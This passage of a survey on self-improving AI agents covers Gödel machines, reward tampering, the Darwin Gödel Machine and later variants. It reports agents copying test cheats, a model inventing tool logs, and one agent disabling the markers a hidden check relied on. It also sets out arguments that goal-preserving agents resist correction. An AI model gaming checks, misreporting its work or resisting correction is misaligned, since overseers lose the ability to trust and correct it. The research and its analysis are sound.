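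Developers could also use this method to examine a model trained by reinforcement learning. Biddulph and Carroll gave GEPA the trained model's answers and rewards, and GEPA wrote instructions that helped the untrained model imitate the trained one. In Word Chain, this raised the final reward by 0.18. The instructions describe in words some of what the trained model had learned.

### In-context reward hacking

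An agent can find an exploit just by reading how its earlier work scored, without any change to the model's weights. Alexander Pan and colleagues named this problem in-context reward hacking in 2024. In their example, an agent revises its social media posts to attract more reactions, and the posts become more toxic as well as more popular.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) shows that one agent's exploit can change the behaviour of others. It covers 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each model session as one agent. The tasks came from ImpossibleBench, so each had a faulty test that no correct program could pass. Agents had instructions not to treat test inputs specially and to report any task they couldn't complete. Most experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, which cheated in 7% of cases when it worked alone.

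Vaid then put agents into teams of 4 or 16 with a shared record of their work. After each round, the record listed every agent's program, labeled "accepted" if it had passed the visible tests and "rejected" if not. In the first round the record was empty, and 33% of the agents cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the instructions stating that programs that passed the visible tests would be accepted. Of 68 single agents given that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents given an empty record without it.

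In later rounds, 94% of the agents that saw an accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. These figures alone don't prove that the record caused the difference, since some problems may have tempted every agent in a team. Vaid therefore planted cheats in the record and varied only their number:

| Model | No cheat in the record | One accepted cheat | Three accepted cheats |
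|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. When it could see a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid notes that such rankings may depend on the setting, because an earlier study found that Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats from teammates far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

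Agents copied cheats labelled "rejected" much less often than accepted ones, but most still copied them. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance lowered copying from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw the cheat in the record cheated too.

Agents may have copied accepted cheats because the acceptance suggested that the rule wasn't enforced, and they often cited the acceptance in their reasoning. The record also contains working code for passing a test that honest programs fail, which would explain why agents copied rejected cheats. Removing the cheat from the record would remove both the code and any sign that it was accepted, but Vaid did not test this.

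Warnings from honest agents worked best before a cheat had been accepted. After a warning in the team's chat, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied an accepted one. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the unlabelled work of six neighbours. One planted cheater raised cheating to 11% after one round and 30% three rounds later. When honest agents posted warnings, cheating reached only 12%.

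Every model kept the same weights throughout, so none of this was training in the usual sense. But test results still changed later behaviour, because they determined how programs were labelled, and other agents chose their actions with those programs and labels in their context. An agent's own history can also change its behaviour. When Vaid presented an accepted cheat as the agent's own earlier attempt, 72 of 84 agents repeated it.

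The change also depended on keeping the context. When agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to a new problem with an empty record in the same conversation, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had not seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figure was 39%, close to the comparison group's rate. The change could last longer if developers used the accepted programs as training examples, which is how the goblins passed from one model to the next, but Vaid leaves open whether this would make a cheat permanent.

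## The Gödel machine: rewriting oneself only on proof

Reflexion and GEPA revise an agent's instructions using procedures that people wrote and the agent can't change. In the 1990s, Jürgen Schmidhuber's group at the Swiss institute IDSIA built learners that could also change how they learn. *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement* (Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering, 1997) describes the success-story algorithm, the rule that determined which changes to keep.

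In these learners, a learning step is an action like any other. It takes time, and the policy determines how likely it is. Before changing its settings, the program saves the old ones so that it can restore them. Periodically, it compares the rate of reward since the latest surviving change with the rate since the surviving change before it. If the rate since the latest change isn't higher, the program undoes that change and repeats the comparison for the previous one.

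Suppose a learner makes change A at minute 100, B at minute 200 and C at minute 300. By minute 400 it has 75 points. It then makes change D, and by minute 600 it has 105.

| Counting from | Points at that time | Points per minute since, at minute 400 | Points per minute since, at minute 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The start | 0 | 0.188 | 0.175 |
| Change A | 10 | 0.217 | 0.190 |
| Change B | 30 | 0.225 | 0.188 |
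| Change C | 60 | 0.150 | – |
| Change D | 75 | – | 0.150 |

At minute 400, C's rate of 0.150 is below B's 0.225, so the program undoes C. B's rate is above A's, so A and B stay. At minute 600, D fails in the same way, and this time B fails too, because 0.188 is below 0.190. Only A survives. If R(t) is the total reward at time t and the surviving changes date from t₁, t₂ and so on, they always satisfy

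R(t)/t < [R(t) − R(t₁)]/(t − t₁) < [R(t) − R(t₂)]/(t − t₂) < …

The rule deliberately credits a change with everything that happens after it, because a change to the learning procedure may gain no points itself but lead to better changes later. This can be unfair. B brought in 0.30 points per minute in the 100 minutes before C, the best rate of any period, but was removed because of what happened under C and D.

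In one experiment, a learner searched for short programs that reached a growing set of goals in a maze. Whenever a program worked, its instructions became more likely in later searches. After reaching the fifth goal, the learner was so biased towards that solution that it had trouble finding the sixth. The undo rule removed some of this bias once enough time had passed without reward. With the best settings for each method, the rule cut the total search from 1.82 million steps to 0.87 million. At the end, 63 changes were in force, compared with 996 without the rule.

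A second learner could raise the probability of any of its own instructions, including the one that raised probabilities. It learned to compute a series of functions, from x + y up to (x + y − z)⁸. It made its self-modifications much more frequent early on, then rarer again near the end, when there was little left to learn. About 200 of the roughly 500,000 changes survived.

The learner also has some control over when the checks happen. *Lifelong Credit Assignment with the Success-Story Algorithm* (Schmidhuber, 2011) presents this as a strength, because the learner can wait until its reward statistics are reliable. But a bad change can also delay its own evaluation for a while. The rule can undo a change only after the change has taken effect, so it can't protect against one that destroys the learner.

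### Proof before the change

The Gödel machine, named after the logician Kurt Gödel, needs a proof in advance. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes a program that contains a formal description of everything relevant to its future rewards. For the delivery robot, the axioms would cover:

- how each instruction changes the computer's memory
- the program's own initial code
- the surroundings, for example that the park gate is locked on one morning in four
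- the rewards and costs, including the cost of computing time
- the utility function, such as the expected sum of rewards over the rest of the robot's life
- ordinary logic, arithmetic and probability theory.

There is nothing circular about a program that contains its own description. Some simple programs print their own code. The machine then works as follows:

1. One part of the program deals with the world, using any ordinary method, such as reinforcement learning.
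2. Another part, the proof searcher, runs alongside it. It tries out small programs that write proofs and propose replacement code.
3. The searcher looks for a proof that running the replacement code now has a higher utility than continuing with the present code.
4. When it finds one, the machine runs the replacement code, which may rewrite anything, including the proof searcher and the axioms.

Schmidhuber's optimality theorem assumes a formally specified utility function and consistent axioms. Under these assumptions, any rewrite the machine carries out is globally optimal, in the sense that starting it now has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to find an alternative.

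This is because "continuing with the present code" in the third step includes continuing to search, along with every rewrite the searcher would find later. Suppose the robot would deliver 1,000 parcels in its life with its present route-finder. Rewrite X would raise that to 1,100 but delete the proof searcher. If the searcher is left running, it will find rewrite Y tomorrow, which would raise the total to 1,300. The machine rejects X because waiting for Y would deliver more parcels. A version of X that kept the searcher could be accepted, since the machine could still find Y the next day.

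To justify a rewrite, the machine must prove that making it now is better than continuing to search. Schmidhuber argues that it can do this without knowing what the search would find, because it only has to prove which option is better, not how good each one is. For example, doubling the speed of one of the searcher's subroutines will almost certainly save more time than the rewrite takes. In his other example, an agent has an empty fridge at 8 pm and the shops close at 8.30. It can prove that it should leave now, then work out the route on the way.

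The Gödel machine is "optimal" in a sense weaker than the word suggests, because the theorem still holds for a machine that never finds a proof and runs its initial code forever. Schmidhuber calls the method theoretically much more powerful than the success-story algorithm, which only measures what has already happened. But that older algorithm ran on real computers and solved problems, while the Gödel machine paper ends with the open question of which theorems a practical version should start with.

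### Useful changes without a usable proof

Gödel showed that any consistent formal system capable of ordinary arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. The machine may therefore be unable to prove that some useful rewrites are useful, and it has to ignore them. Schmidhuber is unworried because he thinks people could do little better in such cases. He isn't quite right, since people often adopt improvements because they worked in a trial, as the success-story algorithm did.

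Computing time is probably the bigger obstacle. The initial searcher works in phases, and in phase i it runs each proof-writing program of probability P for up to 2ⁱ × P steps. If there are ten equally likely instructions, a program of three instructions has a probability of 1/1,000. If it needs 50,000 steps to write its proof, it gets them in phase 26, after the search has used up to 134 million steps. For a program of six instructions that also needs 50,000 steps, the search may take up to 137 billion. The machine can replace this searcher with a faster one, but only after the slow one has found the required proof.

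Theorem provers have improved since 2003. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin argues that progress in verification and language models makes it worthwhile again to require proofs for self-modifications. She proposes proving properties of the system itself, which are easier to state formally than a rewrite's effect on all future rewards. Other researchers have replaced proof with testing, including Wang, Piękos, Schmidhuber and colleagues in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*.

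The description of the world can also be wrong. Consistency only rules out contradictions, so the axioms could include the claim that the park gate is always open, even if it is sometimes locked. From that axiom, the robot could prove that the main road is never worth taking and delete the road from its program to save memory. The proof would be valid, but the robot would be stuck the first morning the gate was locked. Axioms can instead express uncertainty by assigning probabilities to many possible worlds, but then the proof depends on those probabilities.

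### Trusting a successor

Suppose the robot's program, version 1, has to decide whether to install version 2, which uses the same axioms but finds proofs faster. Version 2 will take any road it can prove safe. Version 1 can't check those roads one by one, because a reasoner that could predict a smarter successor in detail would already be as smart as that successor. *New report* (2015), from the research institute MIRI, calls this the Vingean principle. Version 1 therefore needs a general guarantee that if version 2 can prove a road safe, the road is safe.

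A theorem by the logician Martin Löb stands in the way. If a system can prove "if φ is provable, then φ is true", it can already prove φ. With □ for "the system can prove", the theorem is

□(□φ → φ) → □φ.

Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, gives a derivation that runs roughly like this. Let φ be "the bridge road is safe".

1. Suppose the system can prove "if φ is provable, then φ is true".
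2. There is a sentence L that is equivalent to "if L is provable, then φ is true". Any system with enough arithmetic can express such sentences.
3. If L is provable, the system can also prove that L is provable. Together these give a proof of φ. The system can follow this reasoning itself, so it proves "if L is provable, then φ is provable".
4. Combined with the first step, this gives "if L is provable, then φ is true". But that is equivalent to L, so the system has now proved L.
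5. Since L is provable, φ follows.

The argument is the same whether or not the bridge is still standing, so if version 1 had its guarantee for every road, it could prove every road safe, including one with a collapsed bridge. A consistent version 1 can have the guarantee only for roads it could prove safe on its own, which defeats the purpose of building a smarter successor.

Schmidhuber argues that one proof covers all later rewrites, because the utility of a rewrite includes everything it leads to. But if the successor also rewrites itself only on proof, a proof about it may need the step "its later rewrites will be good, because it will have proved them good", which Löb's theorem blocks. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) argues that a machine considering a rewrite can't even affirm that its present reasoning is sound. This would make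 a Gödel machine too cautious. It could still approve a subroutine that gives the same outputs faster, since the same later proofs would follow either way.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, looked for agents that would approve building very similar agents, in a repeating pattern. Loosening the logic carries a risk. According to *Problems of Self-reference in Self-improving Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, naive approaches either fail to justify obviously safe rewrites or let an agent put off an important task forever, because each version can reason that tomorrow's version will do it. Ahrenbach proposes two logics with weaker axioms that avoid Löb's theorem, while *Paradoxes of rational agency* suggests limiting which parts of its code a machine may rewrite. MIRI thought it unlikely that real agents would rely entirely on proofs, but studied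 proofs as the best available model of abstract reasoning about a successor.

### Would an agent change its own objective?

A Gödel machine may rewrite its utility function, but only if it can prove that the new one is better according to the old one. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that any sufficiently intelligent system would try to preserve its goals. His argument, which Everitt and colleagues set out to formalise, can be put in four steps:

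1. The agent chooses actions by their expected results, judged by its present goal.
2. Changing its goal is an action, and one of the results is that its future self will pursue the new goal.
3. A future self with a different goal will usually do less for the present goal.
4. So the agent will usually judge the change to be a bad one and leave its goal alone.

The third step has exceptions. A new utility function might lead to the same choices with less computation, for instance. The first two steps are descriptions of a particular kind of agent, and Everitt and colleagues show that the conclusion fails for other kinds. They compare three:

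- A hedonistic agent judges each future moment by the goal it will have then.
- An ignorant agent judges the future by its present goal but assumes that it will go on acting as it does now, whatever it changes.
- A realistic agent judges the future by its present goal and takes into account how a change would affect its later actions.

The chess agent from the first section can replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose its chess utility averages 0.6 per step while it is trying to win, and would average 0.1 if it stopped trying. With a discount factor of 0.9, a steady utility of u per step adds up to 10u.

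| Agent | Value of keeping the goal | Value of replacing it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Replaces it |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Indifferent, so it may replace it by accident |
| Realistic | 6 | 1 | Keeps it |

After the change, the hedonistic agent might not care what happens to it, or it might care only about surviving so it can keep enjoying its perfect score. The second outcome worries Everitt and colleagues more, because such an agent could be hard to stop.

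They proved that every optimal policy for a realistic agent makes only harmless modifications. An earlier result, in Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), required that the agent modify itself only for a strict gain. The newer theorem holds however the agent breaks ties, but it assumes that the agent knows what each modification would do.

A realistic agent protects a bad goal as firmly as a good one. If its designers made a mistake in the utility function, it will resist their attempts to correct it. If they meant the function to change as the agent learned what people want, the agent may rewrite itself to stop learning. It may also remove its own exploration, since exploring usually lowers reward in the short run. All three kinds of agent are idealised maximisers, and Turner's argument about what rewards strengthen implies that a trained neural network may not be any of them.

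### The delusion box

Keeping the original goal doesn't help if the goal is to receive a high reward. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau imagine a "delusion box" between the world and the agent's sensors. The agent can program the box to change what it observes, including its reward. Using the box to raise the reward is reward tampering, which means changing the process that produces the reward instead of doing the task. The boat in CoastRunners didn't tamper with its reward, because it earned its points under the game's rules.

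Ring and Orseau consider four agents, each an ideal learner with unlimited computing power. The reinforcement-learning agent sets the box to give it the maximum reward of 1 at every step. Let P be the probability it assigns to the box being there, and r̄ the average reward it expects if the box is there but it doesn't use it. Using the box is then worth at least P × 1 per step, and leaving it alone is worth at most P × r̄ + (1 − P) × 1. The agent will therefore use the box, at the latest, when

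P > 1/(2 − r̄).

The probability must be above 67% if r̄ is 0.5, and above 91% if r̄ is 0.9. These thresholds favour honest behaviour because they assume that trying a box that doesn't exist earns nothing, and that honest work in a world without one earns the maximum. A real agent might switch at a much lower probability.

The other three agents have no reward signal:

- The goal-seeking agent wants to observe that it has reached its goal, the sooner the better. If the box can show it the right observation in one step and the real goal takes five, a 6.25% chance that the box exists is enough.
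- The prediction-seeking agent wants to predict its observations, so it has the box show it something predictable.
- The knowledge-seeking agent wants to learn about the world. It avoids constant use of the box, because observations it has programmed itself teach it nothing.

Ring and Orseau argue for these claims but do not fully prove them. Only the last agent behaves as intended, but its sole aim is to learn, and few designers want such an agent.

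The delusion box doesn't change the agent's objective, so even a realistic agent that aims to maximise the reward it receives would use it. Ring and Orseau note that a Gödel machine wouldn't prevent this either. A proof that the box delivers the maximum reward forever might be relatively easy to find. Schmidhuber mentions environments where the best policy is to repeat one pleasurable action as fast as possible, and accepts that the machine may then delete most of its software, including the proof searcher. He calls such environments "uninteresting", but a delusion box could turn any environment into one.

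Tampering does not necessarily make an agent passive. Ring and Orseau also let the environment alter the agent's code. In a simplified case, the agent gets the maximum reward as long as its code stays intact, so a reward-maximiser has the same best policy as an agent whose only goal is to survive.

One remedy is to define the agent's objective in terms of the state of the world, as its model represents it, rather than its observations. A robot whose objective is to get parcels to the clinic would predict that programming the box moves no parcels, so it would have no reason to use it. The designers would then have to specify what counts as a parcel at the clinic inside a model that the robot has learned for itself. The model also has to be accurate. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* accepts this, but argues that agents with bad models have simpler ways to fail.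 For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot themselves while trying to dry their hair.

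## The Darwin Gödel Machine: rewriting oneself on test scores

The Darwin Gödel Machine drops the original Gödel machine's requirement to prove that a rewrite is beneficial, and instead tests each rewrite by running it. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, argue that in practice nobody can prove that a change to an AI system will be beneficial. A new testing tool, for example, might help a coding agent on one project and hinder it on another. In their system, a coding agent edits a copy of its own code, and a benchmark measures how many programming tasks the edited copy can solve. The success-story algorithm also judged changes by their results, but a bad change stayed in effect in the learner until the next check, whereas a bad edit here affects only the copy.

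### One iteration

The system starts with one simple agent, made up of a language model, a tool for running commands, and an editor that can only display or overwrite whole files. It stores this agent and its working descendants in an archive. Each iteration then goes as follows:

1. The program picks a parent from the archive.
2. It picks at random one of the tasks that the parent failed. On SWE-bench, it sometimes assigns a general goal written by the researchers instead, such as avoiding empty answers.
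3. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 reads the parent's code, the log of the failed attempt and the results of the hidden tests. It proposes one general improvement and writes it up as a request to a programmer.
4. The parent carries out this request on a copy of its own code. The copy is the child.
5. The child attempts ten benchmark tasks, then 50 more if it does well enough. On SWE-bench, the strongest children attempt another 140.
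6. If the child runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent. Otherwise the program discards it.

The chance of picking a parent in the first step is proportional to

w = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−10(α − 0.5)</sup>) × 1 / (1 + n),

where α is the share of tasks the agent solves and n is the number of its working children. The first factor favours high scores, and the second favours agents that have had few chances to produce a child. Suppose the archive contains only agent A, which solves 50% of its tasks, and agent B, which solves 30%.

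| | Working children | Weight | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, at first | 0 | 0.500 | 81% |
| B, at first | 0 | 0.119 | 19% |
| A, later | 4 | 0.100 | 46% |
| B, later | 0 | 0.119 | 54% |

After A has had four working children, the program is slightly more likely to pick B, although B is much the weaker agent.

An agent can change its tools, its prompts and the order of its steps, but not the weights of the language models, the selection formula, the archive, the benchmark or the diagnosis by o1. Zhang and colleagues kept the selection procedure fixed because evolving it too might have required far more computation. They also assume that an agent that gets better at coding tasks gets better at improving itself, since editing its own code is a coding task.

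### Results after 80 iterations

Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 80 iterations on SWE-bench Verified and, separately, on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in six languages. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the edits in both runs. It also attempted the SWE-bench tasks, while OpenAI's o3-mini attempted the Polyglot ones.

On 200 SWE-bench tasks, the best agent solved 50.0%, up from 20.0% for the starting agent. OpenHands, the best verified open-source agent at the time, solved 51.0% of the same tasks. The run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. On the 50 Polyglot tasks used for selection, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0%, and on the full benchmark it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Part of the 38.0% was probably luck, since the program picked the best of dozens of agents by their scores on only 50 tasks.

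OpenAI concluded in February 2026 that SWE-bench Verified had lost its value as a measure, because models had seen some of the problems in training and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions (Epoch AI, 2026, *SWE-bench Verified*). Memorised solutions can't explain the whole rise in scores, because the first and last agents used the same language model. But better tools might have helped the model reproduce fixes it had already seen.

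The changes behind the rise were mostly ordinary engineering. One agent let its editor show a chosen range of lines. Another stopped overwriting whole files and instead used a command that replaces one exact piece of text with another, and many later agents descended from that agent. The best agent on SWE-bench also checked its own answers. If it had changed nothing, or only test files, it restored the original code and tried again, up to a total of three attempts. Other changes made the agent write several solutions and have a language model choose between them. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their own parents.

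Zhang and colleagues compared the full system with three simpler ones:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, so each edit builds on the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| The best agent so far is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |

Without the archive, the system made almost no progress. The advantage of self-editing agents over a fixed editor is less certain, because the 11-point gap on SWE-bench comes from one run of each. Three further runs of the full system on Polyglot scored similarly, averaging 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

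The researchers also tried the best agents with other language models and on the other benchmark:

| Best agent from | Tested on | Starting agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench with o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench | Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |
| Polyglot | Polyglot with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
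| Polyglot | Polyglot with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

The agent from the SWE-bench run carried over well, which is good evidence that its tools are useful in general and that it hadn't simply stored answers from the hidden tests that o1 had read. Zhang and colleagues also found no sign of stored answers in the logs and edits. The agent from the Polyglot run carried over much less. The gains in the last two rows are about three tasks each on a benchmark of 225, well within the range of chance, although the researchers count them as evidence of transfer.

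### The agent that removed the markers

Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes claimed to have used a tool when it had not. When its context was very long, it would write a command and an invented result as ordinary text. In one case it produced a log of six passing tests that it had never run. Sakana AI, which developed the system with the University of British Columbia, explains in *The Darwin Gödel Machine* that such a log is harmful because it becomes part of the agent's context, and the agent later relies on it as proof that its code works.

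Zhang and colleagues looked for a remedy by running the Darwin Gödel Machine for 150 iterations and testing every agent on three SWE-bench tasks. An agent earned up to one point per task for a log without invented tool use. If the log was clean, the agent could earn a second point for using tools every time it called the language model. The final score was the average over the three tasks, so the maximum was 2.

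To detect invented tool use, the agent's code added special markers to the record of every real tool call. These markers were in the model's context, so when the model made up a tool call, it tended to copy them into its own text. A checking program searched that text for the markers. The researchers hid this program from the agents and told them not to change the markers.

One agent reached the perfect score of 2.0 after only two modifications in its lineage. It had rewritten the logging code so that real tool calls no longer left markers. The model then had no markers to copy and the check found none, but the underlying problem remained. This was reward tampering because the edit disabled part of the process that produced the score. Another agent scored 1.67 without tampering, partly by removing tool results from its text when no tool had run.

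According to Sakana AI, the researchers caught the trick because the archive keeps a traceable record of every change. Anyone could read the edit that removed the markers, much as they could read the exploits in GEPA's prompts. The researchers also found that such tricks were more common when the agents could see the checking program.

Choosing by score alone would have selected the wrong agent. The edit looks like routine tidying, and a comment in the code describes it as a switch to a "structured format". The record doesn't show whether the model meant to defeat the check. The selection procedure would have favoured the edit either way, because it uses only the score.

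### Did the failures guide the edits?

The rising scores suggest that the system works as designed, with o1 identifying why an agent failed and the agent then fixing the fault. But scores would also rise if the edits had little to do with the failures and the archive kept those that happened to help. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (He, 2026) tested this using the logs that Zhang and colleagues had published.

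The test is possible because the program chose at random which failed task to show o1. Suppose a parent failed ten tasks, o1 saw one of them, and the child solves two of the ten. If it made no difference which failure o1 saw, the chance that the child solved that one is 2 in 10. If the diagnosis did guide the edit, children should solve the task o1 saw more often than that. The test is fair however good or bad a child is, because it compares the child's result on the task o1 saw with its results on its parent's other failures.

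He applied this to 145 modifications from six runs, including the versions with a fixed editor and with no archive. By chance alone, about 16.4 of the children would have repaired the failure that prompted the edit, but only 12 did. The repair rate was 8.3% for those failures and 11.6% for the parents' other failures, a difference of −3.3 percentage points with a 95% confidence interval from −8.2 to +2.0. This makes a large benefit from seeing a failure unlikely, but it doesn't show that seeing a failure made its repair less likely. If seeing a failure had raised its chance of repair by 8 points, the test would have detected this 89% of the time.

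Child agents were also not noticeably better at other failed tasks in the same programming language or from the same software project. The proposals were often generic. Early in the SWE-bench run, o1 responded to three different failures in two projects with the same suggestion, to let the editor change a range of lines.

That example also shows that feedback could be essential without the test detecting it. If a poor editing tool causes most of an agent's failures, the log of any one of them may reveal the problem, and a better tool will help with the others as much as with the one that o1 saw. The instructions to o1 encouraged such edits by asking for improvements that were not specific to one task. The test can also miss small effects, and it covers only one system with models from 2024.

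### How selection alone can raise the score

If edits were generally useful, whatever prompted them, the average child should score higher than its parent. In the main SWE-bench run, the average change over 39 edits was +1.1 percentage points (standard deviation 7.2), too small to distinguish from zero. A typical edit repaired about seven tasks and broke about six. The run without an archive is another test of whether edits help on average, because it kept every working edit, good or bad. It started at 20%, and no agent in 80 iterations scored above 23.3%. He calculates that an average gain of more than about half a point per edit would be hard to reconcile with this result.

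Selection can still turn such edits into steady progress. Suppose each edit is equally likely to raise or lower an agent's score by 6 percentage points. An agent that keeps every edit gains nothing on average. If a program instead discards every loss and builds on every gain, the score rises from 20% to 50% in about ten edits.

He simulated the real procedure with edits whose average effect was zero. The simulation used the Darwin Gödel Machine's selection rules, and he took the spread of the effects, the noise in the tests and the share of child agents that worked from the logs. He ran it 2,000 times for each version of the system.

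| Version | Highest score in the real run | Median in the simulation | Range of 90% of simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50% | 51% | 37–65% |
| Fixed editor | 39% | 44% | 31–59% |
| No archive | 23% | 24% | 23–27% |

The simulation shows that selection can produce the observed rise even when the edits have no average benefit. It doesn't show that the rise actually happened this way, and it isn't an independent prediction, because its settings come from the same runs. An average benefit of zero also doesn't mean that the model contributed nothing. Random changes to a program would nearly always break it, while about half the edits in the full system produced a working agent, and some of those agents were considerably better than their parents.

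The share of working children may also explain why agents that edited themselves did better than a fixed editor. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to compounding, in which better agents make better edits. He found no evidence that the children of better agents improved more. But when agents edited themselves on SWE-bench, 49% of attempts produced a working child, compared with 33% when the starting agent made every edit. Between the first and second halves of the run, the rate rose from 43% to 55% with self-editing and fell from 42% to 23% with the starting agent as editor. The starting agent apparently had more trouble editing descendants as they became less like it, which left fewer candidates to select from.

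### Experiments in which feedback did help

He also ran controlled experiments, and in several of them the feedback clearly guided the edits. In the first, Qwen3-4B, a small model with 4 billion weights, answered 180 reasoning questions using a short set of written instructions. He then gave the model one question it had got wrong and the correct answer, and it revised the instructions. He tried this with sensible instructions and with instructions containing planted errors, such as a rule to round arithmetic results to the nearest ten.

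| Setting | Repair of the failure that prompted the edit | Repair of other failures | Average change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine, all six runs | 8.3% | 11.6% | +1.1 points (main SWE-bench run) |
| Qwen3-4B, sensible instructions | 51.9% | 27.4% | −19.0 points |
| Qwen3-4B, planted errors | 60.7% | 24.4% | +5.4 points |

In the middle row, the edits followed the feedback but made the model much worse. With the revised instructions, the model failed 31% of the questions it had previously answered correctly. In over half of these failures, it ran out of space or gave its answer in a format the scoring program did not accept, because many revisions had rewritten the line that kept the reasoning short and set the answer format. With planted errors, a single edit could fix many failures at once, and most revisions left that line unchanged.

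A second study protected the format instructions from editing and measured results on separate questions. It kept the failed question the same and varied the feedback. Qwen3-4B repaired the failure 20 percentage points more often when the feedback showed that failure than when it showed a different one from the same category. For Phi-4-mini, a small model from Microsoft, the difference was 7 points and not statistically significant.

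The study also included an agent that answered questions about a shop's database by writing small programs, with bugs planted in its helper code. For this agent, feedback from a similar failure was as useful as feedback from the failure itself, while feedback from an unrelated one was much less useful. Here feedback helped because several failures shared a cause, a situation the test on the logs can't detect. The agent's score on new questions rose by 11.2 points when the edit was also restricted to the faulty piece of code, compared with 4.4 points when the agent was free to rewrite everything.

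Scores on new questions improved mainly where there was an identifiable fault to repair. With sensible instructions and no planted error, neither eight rounds of revision nor the prompt optimiser GEPA noticeably improved the average score. He's experiments differ from the Darwin Gödel Machine in many ways, so they can't show why its edits were less directed. One likely reason is that the agent making the edit saw only o1's general proposal and not the failure itself.

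### Changing how parents are chosen

Three successors each change a different part of the system. The Huxley–Gödel Machine (2025) changes how the system chooses a parent. It judges an agent by the combined results of the agent and all its descendants, a group biologists call a clade, because a high-scoring agent doesn't necessarily produce good descendants.

Suppose agent A has solved 12 of 20 tasks, but its descendants have solved only 15 of 60. Agent B has solved 8 of 20, and its descendants have solved 36 of 60. If both have the same number of children, the Darwin Gödel Machine would favour A because A's own score is higher. The Huxley–Gödel Machine compares their clades, meaning each agent together with its descendants. A's clade has solved 27 of 80 and B's has solved 44 of 80. For each agent, it draws a random number from a distribution centred near the clade's success rate, then picks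 the agent with the highest number. Here it would nearly always pick B. The distribution is wider when there are few results, so new agents still have a chance of being picked.

According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), the designers proved that, under certain assumptions, knowing the true long-term potential of every clade would be enough to imitate the original Gödel machine, but a real system has to estimate that potential from a limited number of descendants. The method makes better use of edits that turn out well but does not improve the edits themselves.

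### Giving each edit more evidence

*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the Huxley–Gödel Machine's way of choosing parents but bases edits on more kinds of evidence. Some edits still start from one failed attempt. Others start from the same agent's attempts at two tasks, to reveal a recurring weakness. A third kind starts from a comparison of attempts at the same task by agents from different lineages, so an agent that failed can learn from one that succeeded. The comparisons use records from earlier tests, so they need no further testing.

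Both systems had the same starting agent, the same language model (Qwen3.6-35B-A3B) and the same budget of 200 evaluations and 24 edits. The last two rows of the table give results for the agents from the Polyglot runs on other benchmarks, without further changes to the agents.

| Benchmark | Starting agent | Huxley–Gödel Machine | Mendel Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (60 tasks) | 68.3% | 73.3% | 78.3% |
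| Polyglot (60 tasks) | 50.8% | 77.9% | 93.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 16.7% | 13.3% | 26.7% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 41.7% | 43.3% | 55.0% |

The lead on Polyglot is large, and the gains on the other benchmarks suggest the new tools are useful beyond Polyglot. On SWE-bench Verified, the lead is only three tasks. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the cost of the experiments limited how many times they could repeat them. When they removed the comparisons between lines, the Polyglot score fell to 74.6%, slightly below the Huxley–Gödel Machine's, even though the reduced system still had one more kind of evidence than that machine. Differences of a few points between runs are therefore hard to interpret.

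Comparing failures is a way to look for a shared cause, which fits He's finding that feedback works best when failures have one. But the final scores don't show whether the edits were better directed. In a mathematical model of the system, Liu and colleagues found an advantage only when they assumed that comparisons make an edit more likely to repair a fault. They could test that assumption in the real system by picking the failures at random, as the Darwin Gödel Machine did, and reporting how often each edit repaired the failures that prompted it.

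### Making the improver editable

The Darwin Gödel Machine turns a failure into a proposal using a procedure that people wrote for coding. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes that procedure part of the program that the agent can edit. A hyperagent has one part that does the task and another that modifies the whole program, including itself. The language models' weights, the tests and, in the main experiments, the method for choosing parents remain fixed.

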